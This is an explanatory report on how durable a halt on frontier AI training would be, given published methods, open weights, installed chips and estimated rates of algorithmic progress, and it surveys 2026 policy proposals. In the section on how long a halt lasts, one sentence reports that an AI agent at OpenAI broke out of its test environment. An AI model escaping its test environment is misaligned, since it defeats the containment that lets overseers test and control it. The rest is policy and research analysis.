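# How long a halt on frontier AI could last when the knowledge is already published

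## What a halt would stop and what would remain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, and a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest. A halt on frontier AI is an enforced stop to training systems more capable than these. It could have a planned end, perhaps after some months, in which case it is called a pause, or it could have no set end.

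People who favor a halt fear that developers will soon build systems that nobody can control, or that would help attackers make biological weapons or cripple computer networks. Opponents point to the medical and scientific benefits of further progress, and to the advantage that any country would gain by carrying on while others stopped. A government could stop the next large training run without removing the knowledge, models, and hardware that already exist. Researchers have published many of the methods behind today's systems, and anyone can download capable models. Thousands of engineers know the work, and millions of suitable chips are already in data centers.

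### How developers build and run a model

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first pre-train the model with software that feeds it trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. They then refine it on smaller sets of curated examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The result is a file of numbers. Inference means running the finished model on new input.

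Training an AI model takes far more computation than generating an answer with it (inference). Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps. By a standard approximation, pre-training takes 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens, and inference takes 2 × N operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit of capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so 5,000 of them would need about five weeks. A 1,000-token answer from the finished model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about half a second on one H100 at that rate, and a single eight-chip server can hold the whole model.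 Frontier training runs are many times larger than this example, but they still take far more computation than an answer does.

Most proposals for a halt target training because it requires a large, conspicuous concentration of hardware, while someone who already has the weights can run them on very little.

Capability depends on four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and people. More compute lets developers train bigger models on more data, and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Data now includes practice tasks for reinforcement learning and the outputs of stronger models, which developers use to train weaker ones (distillation). People choose the experiments and find out why runs go wrong, although AI has begun to do part of this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names AI's growing ability to build its successors as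 the main reason for faster progress since the summer.

These inputs can partly replace one another, and the length of a halt depends heavily on that. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Suppose the law limits every training run to L operations, a dangerous capability would need K operations with today's methods, and better methods divide the requirement by a factor g each year. A developer who never breaks the law then reaches the dangerous capability after

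t = log(K / L) / log(g) years.

With invented numbers, if K is 100 times the limit L and g is 3, the formula gives a little over four years. It gives two years if g is 10 and more than eleven if g is 1.5. At g = 3, setting the limit ten times lower adds about two years. The formula ignores cheating and treats g as constant, which is doubtful because a halt would stop the large experiments in which researchers find and test some of their improvements.

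### What a halt can reach

A halt acts on each input differently, and on the models that already exist.

| | What a halt can stop | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large training runs; production and sale of new AI chips; new data centers | Installed chips, which can run existing models or train smaller ones |
| Algorithms | Research at known companies and laboratories; publication of new results | Papers, public code, and methods that companies have kept secret |
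| Data | Big new collection projects | Public text, copied datasets, the outputs of existing models |
| People | Paid work on frontier projects | The researchers and engineers themselves |
| Trained models | New releases; access through a company's servers | Open weights on private machines; unreleased weights inside companies |

Papers, open weights, chips and staff would all remain after a halt, but some would be harder to control than others. Papers and open weights (model parameters that a developer has published for anyone to copy, run and modify) cannot be recalled once enough people have downloaded them. Chips are easier to control because a large cluster needs a building and a lot of power, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it. Staff fall somewhere in between. A government can forbid them to do certain work, but they would keep their tacit knowledge, which is skill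 learned by practice that documents do not fully convey.

Unreleased weights sit in the data centers of a few companies, so a government could order the owners to seal or delete them. But a rule that stops only the release of new models leaves the strongest ones in use inside those companies. For example, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Research can continue inside the company with models that the public does not have. Unreleased weights could also be stolen, and a thief who copies the file obtains the result of the whole training run.

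Developers can also make existing models more useful without another frontier training run, by giving them better tools, letting them work longer on each problem, or fine-tuning them cheaply for a single purpose. A halt on frontier training alone would leave all of this legal.

### Three questions about how long a halt lasts

When people argue over how long a halt would "last", they often mean different things.

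How long a halt lasts depends partly on whether legislatures, courts and foreign partners keep the rule in force. The voluntary delays of 2026 give some idea of the pressure they would face. In September, after an AI agent at OpenAI broke out of its test environment, the company suspended work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next models from November to January at the earliest. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If six weeks is a serious sacrifice for a leading company, a halt of several years would have to bind its competitors too.

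The most important measure of durability here is how long the halt keeps anyone from reaching dangerous capability. A law could remain in force for twenty years but stop preventing this after four. Developers might reach that capability legally by improving algorithms while staying below the limit, or a party that had promised to stop might run a covert project. A halt in only one country would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

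Progress could be faster after the halt than before it, because developers may have better methods by then and possibly a compute overhang, a stock of chips that built up unused in the meantime. A two-year halt could therefore delay a given capability by much less than two years.

Even for a small rule, the delay it causes can differ greatly from its stated length. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in a simulation of AI-driven research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Applying a 60-day wait to every new frontier model postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait postponed it by 37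 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exact figures depend on one contested simulation, but a ban on using the newest system causes little delay whenever the previous one is nearly as good.

### What people were proposing in late 2026

Most of the prominent proposals would slow frontier development or prepare the means to slow it. Only one proposal below, a bill from two members of Congress, would order a general stop to advanced AI development in the United States.

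The mildest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. At the launch on July 28, Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to pause or slow down. The statement later reached 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It specifies neither a limit nor a duration. The signatories admit that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier, a problem that also applies to every stronger proposal. A policy report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) took up the request and recommended that Washington use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of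 verifying an agreement.

Amodei's September essay went further, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and has since begun working with them. In the sequel of November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists its five parts:

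- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- mandatory testing, with power to block releases and internal training;
- embedded evaluators;
- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days;
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

The testing powers and thresholds could stop a particular model, possibly for a long time, but the plan as a whole is a slowdown because a developer who satisfies the tests may continue. The plan is an outline for legislators and binds nobody. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes as experimental. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly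 reception outside Anthropic.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A company that reached a limit and could not show the safeguards would in effect have to halt. But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Until someone settles those points, no one can estimate how long a halt under the proposal would last.

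The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a full halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and review procedures. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly Congress and the agency acted. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. It gives no compute limit for the pause and does not define "advanced". The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could include weights held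 by American companies. The summary does not cover papers or copies abroad, beyond a policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls.

Sources disagree about whether the bill to ban artificial superintelligence was introduced on September 3. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called it "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, while the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it. The sponsor's own wording is the safer guide. The bill's support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An earlier Sanders draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed protective legislation, but companies could keep training models in the data centers they already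 have.

Some critics want much more than the companies offer. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

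### Two opposed intuitions

Many people's first reaction is that published knowledge makes any halt futile. Copying a paper or a model costs almost nothing, and no law can make readers forget. As methods improve, a given capability requires less hardware, so more parties become able to defy the halt each year. Amodei's use of the word "infeasible" fits this view, as does the remark that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, although the obstacle he stresses is rivalry with authoritarian states.

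Controlling chips could instead make the published knowledge nearly useless. Even with a complete recipe, a group with 100 H100s would need almost 800 years to carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic makes a related argument in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, saying that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" but a shortage of compute holds them back. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and keeping a rival behind is easier than keeping everyone below a fixed level. In the same policy paper, Anthropic concedes that the Chinese laboratories have stayed close and blames loopholes in the export controls. A skeptic could take this as a sign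 that chip controls leak in practice, or that knowledge makes up for more of the missing hardware than Anthropic allows.

The disagreement is about two quantities in the formula above, g and the limit L. Those who think a halt would be futile expect g to stay high and the limit to be evaded. Those who rely on chip controls expect the limit to hold, and some of them also expect g to fall once the large experiments stop.

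## Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms improve

Central estimates of g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in the formula above, range from about 2.5 to about 60 for language models, and each has wide error bars. Depending on which estimate is right, the same limit on compute could hold for most of a decade or fail within two years.

Nobody can measure g directly, because developers change their methods, data and budgets at the same time. Researchers infer it from the release dates, training compute and test scores of past models.

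### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to estimate g is to track the least training compute used to reach a fixed capability level, such as a score of 60% on some test. A researcher finds the first model that reached that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any model before it. The researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives g. If the lowest compute fell from 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024 to 10²⁴ in January 2025, g would be 10.

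Line-fitting needs few assumptions, but only a handful of models set a record at any given performance level, and the estimate can vary greatly with the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly reductions by factors of about 3 and 250,000.

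The alternative is to fit an equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

C = k ln F + b t

where C is a model's capability score, F its training compute and t its release date in years. A year of better methods adds b to the score. Without better methods, a developer could get the same gain by multiplying compute by e^(b/k), so g = e^(b/k). This uses far more of the data, but it counts as algorithmic progress whatever improvement compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after they account for labor and capital. If the equation omits something important, the omission can end up in g.

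### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The best-known figure, about 3 a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a score for how well it predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation in which the prediction error L falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens T grow:

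L = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues then let the "effective" N and T grow by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the growth rates that best fit the data. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers pre-training only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

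Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached a similar figure with newer models. They fitted an equation to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The equation included a separate efficiency level for each major developer. They estimated that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year.

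Benchmarks are hard to use for comparisons over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It estimated k, the effect of compute alone, from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes within each family using the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Capability at a given level of compute rose by 0.297 units a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The separate families gave values of g of 4, 5 and 20, and the uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. Among other reasonable methods, estimating k from all the models together gave a g of 2.7 or 3.5, and an ordinary regression gave 20.

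The highest of the prominent estimates is in Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher took training compute from the research group Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each five-point step on the index, Scher fitted a line to the successive records for least compute between March 2023 and September 2025. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed for a given capability. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

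Prices provide a check that doesn't rely on guesses about training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on three benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though on a graduate-level science test the factor ranged from 1.7 for the lowest scores to 31 for the highest. Some of the decline came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline by a factor of about 3 a year. That estimate covers only the cost of using a finished model, and the cost of training one to the same standard could fall at a different rate.

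Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed most of this work, including the two papers Ho co-wrote, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The error bars across the studies ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. Ho's best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, counting all training compute. Ho thought "the evidence looks pretty shoddy" but doubted that such different approaches would all point to a several-fold improvement a year by coincidence.

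In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives a more recent and lower estimate, a factor of about 2.5 a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). It pools the inference estimate from Gundlach and colleagues with three training estimates, which Tadepalli notes still differ by an order of magnitude. The pooled figure is mainly meant to describe inference, so Ho's factor of 10 remains the more relevant guess for training. Neither figure is precise enough to use for setting a legal limit.

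### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimated catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it. Most earlier work estimated progress at the frontier, meaning how much the best models gain from better methods at a given level of compute. Data from Mertens and colleagues show how widely such measures can differ. Shared methods improved a little over 3-fold a year. Over the whole period of roughly two years, the least compute with which any major developer reached a low fixed score fell 50-fold, or about 6- or 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or somewhere between 60- and 90-fold a year. The same dataset can therefore support an annual rate of 3 or 60, depending on whether the question is about the field as a whole or the least compute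 anyone needed to reach a given score.

All the methods rely on little data. Ho, Denain and colleagues based the k in their central estimate on only 12 Llama models, which Scher considered a worse weakness than those of line-fitting. But one of Scher's lines implies a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, although nobody had made that much progress in that week.

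Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the discussion under Scher's post that the result depended on Grok 3 and one Llama model. Scher reran the numbers without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew the claim, but he still considered the method unreliable because its results were so scattered. Despite this disagreement, their forecasts were fairly close. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold, and Shah's prediction implied about 13-fold.

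The compute figures are often guesses too, because the leading companies rarely publish them. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, based on remarks about its cost, and marks the figure for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative". Line-fitting is especially sensitive to errors in these figures because it picks out the models with the lowest ones. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an improvement of about 200-fold a year, largely because of two wrong entries.

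Differences between laboratories can also bias the estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data, and g comes out too low. If good methods let a laboratory get by with less data, g comes out too high. In one set of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

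There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate was too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β that links training data to prediction error is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get their rate of progress, so Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that they overstated the rate about ninefold. Reducing the growth rate by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and lower g from about 3 to about 1.1. If that were right, better methods would take decades to erode the effect of a limit on compute. Whitfill warns that the experiments and the 2024 study may differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

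Post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, introduces errors in both directions. The 2024 estimate leaves it out and so misses reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later studies count the higher scores that post-training produces but usually omit its compute, so recent models appear to have needed less training compute than they did. Scher believes this made little difference for most models in the data, though Grok 4 was an exception. Reasoning also shifts spending from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because its answers are much longer.

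Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Both make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more skepticism, since newer models also improve on other tasks.

Better data probably accounts for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate more with existing models. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. Anson Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. During a halt, existing models could still serve as teachers, so the compute needed to reproduce today's capabilities would keep falling. But nobody could distill a capability that no model has yet. If the danger lies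 well beyond today's best systems, reaching it under the limit would probably take longer than Scher's catch-up rate implies.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that there is a steady exponential trend. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, credits one large gain to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, once developers had found the right settings for it. Byrnes puts all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at less than a factor of 10 in total, or about 30% a year. Engineering tricks that get more out of each chip have a limit, because no chip can exceed 100% of its capacity. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in inference prices to distillation. Byrnes also thinks that Ho and colleagues' estimate of a factor of 3 a year mostly reflects the Transformer's advantage increasing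 as models grew, an effect that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in retraining experiments.

Byrnes also suspects some double counting in Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year. A company might buy more chips, lose efficiency because they are harder to link together, and then win it back through better engineering. An outsider would already have counted the extra chips as growth in compute, so counting the engineering as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

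As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for about $73 of computing time. The original cost about $43,000, so the price fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes about 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold works out to a little under twofold a year, and Byrnes guesses that better data was the largest part of it. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about frontier models, but it is a reason not to assume that tenfold a year has been normal for long.

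### How long a small cluster would need to catch up

The earlier formula also gives the time a small cluster would need to match a frontier run. If the frontier run used G times as much compute as the cluster can supply, better methods close the gap in

t = ln G / ln g years.

Take a cluster of 16 H100s, or two eight-chip servers. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization for a year, which has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the cluster performs

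16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known, so G is about 2,500. Newer runs are probably larger. Two discussions on the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimate that Anthropic's Mythos took roughly 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The first bases its figure on how many chips the leading companies could power in late 2025. At the top of that range, G would be about 6,500.

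| Yearly factor | Source of the rate | Years to close a gap of 2,500 | Years to close a gap of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Anson Ho's interval | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average, rounded | 1.9 | 2.1 |

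The exact size of the frontier run matters much less than the rate. A run 2.6 times larger adds less than a year at a rate of 3 and about twelve weeks at 60. These figures overstate the difference, because the Mythos estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the small cluster's figure assumes 16-bit, which an H100 performs about half as fast. If the cluster also used 8-bit arithmetic, the larger gap would shrink to about 3,200.

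The choice of target matters more. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. With GPT-5 as the target, the gap is only about 500-fold, and it closes in 5.7, 2.7 or 1.5 years if algorithms improve 3-, 10- or 60-fold a year. In every case, the training run would then take the cluster another year. The resulting model would be about as good as one that already existed at the start of this period.

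The formula also assumes that savings at one scale carry over to another. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Mertens and colleagues did observe reductions of more than 2,500-fold, but only for a score that models had already passed by January 2023. Nobody has shown reductions that large for a frontier capability, so the shortest times in the table are the least certain.

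*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two problems that a high rate creates for a government. First, the government would have to keep lowering its training threshold, the amount of compute above which a run is banned or monitored. At a rate of 10, the threshold would have to fall tenfold every year just to prevent the same capability. Second, a dangerous run could eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

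### Rates from a period of rapid growth

All of these estimates come from years when compute and investment were growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the company's staff was growing 2.3-fold a year. More chips let researchers run more experiments, more staff meant more ideas to try, and larger models could help produce training data for smaller ones.

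A halt would cut off much of this. Known laboratories would lose their largest experiments and probably many of their staff, and some improvements pay off only in large training runs, so g could fall well below its past value. But AI systems now do part of the research, and existing ones would still be available. That could keep g up, an effect that data from before 2026 would hardly show. No study has measured g while frontier compute stood still. The rates in the table are most trustworthy for the first months of a halt, before its effects on research build up.

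## Whether discovery would continue without large training runs

Algorithmic progress could depend on large training runs in two ways. Researchers may need large experiments to find an improvement or check that it works. Or small experiments may be enough, but most of the benefit may appear in models trained with a lot of compute. To the extent that either is true, g would fall during a halt, and a limit on compute would last longer than past rates imply.

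The effect also depends on which runs the law stops. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs behind its products and the other 90% went to experiments. A training threshold high enough to spare those experiments would let most of the company's research continue.

### What past discoveries cost

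In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI researcher Barnett estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they build on. Barnett chose methods that developers had adopted because a highly cited paper may describe something that nobody uses.

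For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations in every training run described in the original paper, including tests with parts of the method removed, and recorded the capacity of the hardware. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no training. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some still needed many chips at once. To test one method of splitting a model across a large cluster, its developers used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

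Barnett then counted how many of the improvements various limits would have ruled out. Capping training compute at GPT-2's level, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each developer to eight H100s. Both limits are extremely strict by current standards, since one server with eight H100s can train GPT-2 in about a week. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone "are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

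The costs vary enormously. The times below assume the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip as the earlier examples.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the published experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
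| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Cuts the memory a model needs while it answers | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1 week |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to balance model size against data | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses a model's working memory | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

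Recent discoveries used much more compute and hardware than older ones. Excluding the nine that needed almost no training, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. Barnett's "about half" is an average over a decade, so it doesn't show this change. Of the eight innovations dated 2024, seven used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than 30 times GPT-2's total, and the eighth was also over the cap. The hardware result is an even weaker guide to current research, because only 23 entries have a hardware figure and none of those dates from 2024. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

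But what researchers used isn't necessarily what they needed. The leading laboratories had plenty of compute. With less of it they would probably run smaller tests, drop unpromising ideas sooner and let their machines run for longer. In a full year, eight H100s can perform about 10²³ operations, which is more than the published experiments used for 29 of the 36 innovations. (Methods for linking many chips would still need the chips.)

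Other gaps in the data make discovery seem to need less compute than it does. Barnett doesn't count failed experiments, which papers seldom report, or the earlier research each innovation built on. A method that works in a small model may also need compute-intensive testing before anyone risks a frontier run on it. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to check a technique called fill-in-the-middle, more than the 6.6 × 10²² its inventors had used. The audit also leaves out methods that closed companies have kept secret and all post-training methods. Post-training experiments have usually needed less compute, although companies now use far more of it for reinforcement learning.

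### Improvements that pay off at scale

A discovery that takes little compute to make can still be of little use to someone with few chips. A team at MIT retrained old and new designs side by side for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

The team started with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components one at a time for older versions. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a small calculation repeated throughout the network) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Most changes gave less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement,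 but the complete modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes the team could not test, the total improvement stayed below 100-fold.

The missing gains appeared when the team varied the size of the models. They compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before 2017, at sizes from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. In both designs, the part of the prediction error that training can remove shrank as a power of compute C, but the exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and only 0.067 for the LSTM. The factor by which a Transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM is therefore proportional to

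C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute almost doubles its advantage. Later refinements don't seem to be scale-dependent, since the exponent fell only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089, when the team returned four components to their early forms.

The other scale-dependent change they identified was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Influential advice from 2020 favored much bigger models with only slightly more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that the two should grow together. Following the old advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

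Extrapolating to a 2023 frontier run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the calculation extends the trend over almost five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain to 485 or 35,860, and another version of the same check gives a range from 17 to more than two million. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, so the comparison may also understate how well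 LSTMs can perform. The finding that Transformers gain more from scale is much more certain than the exact percentage, since an earlier study of speech models found it too.

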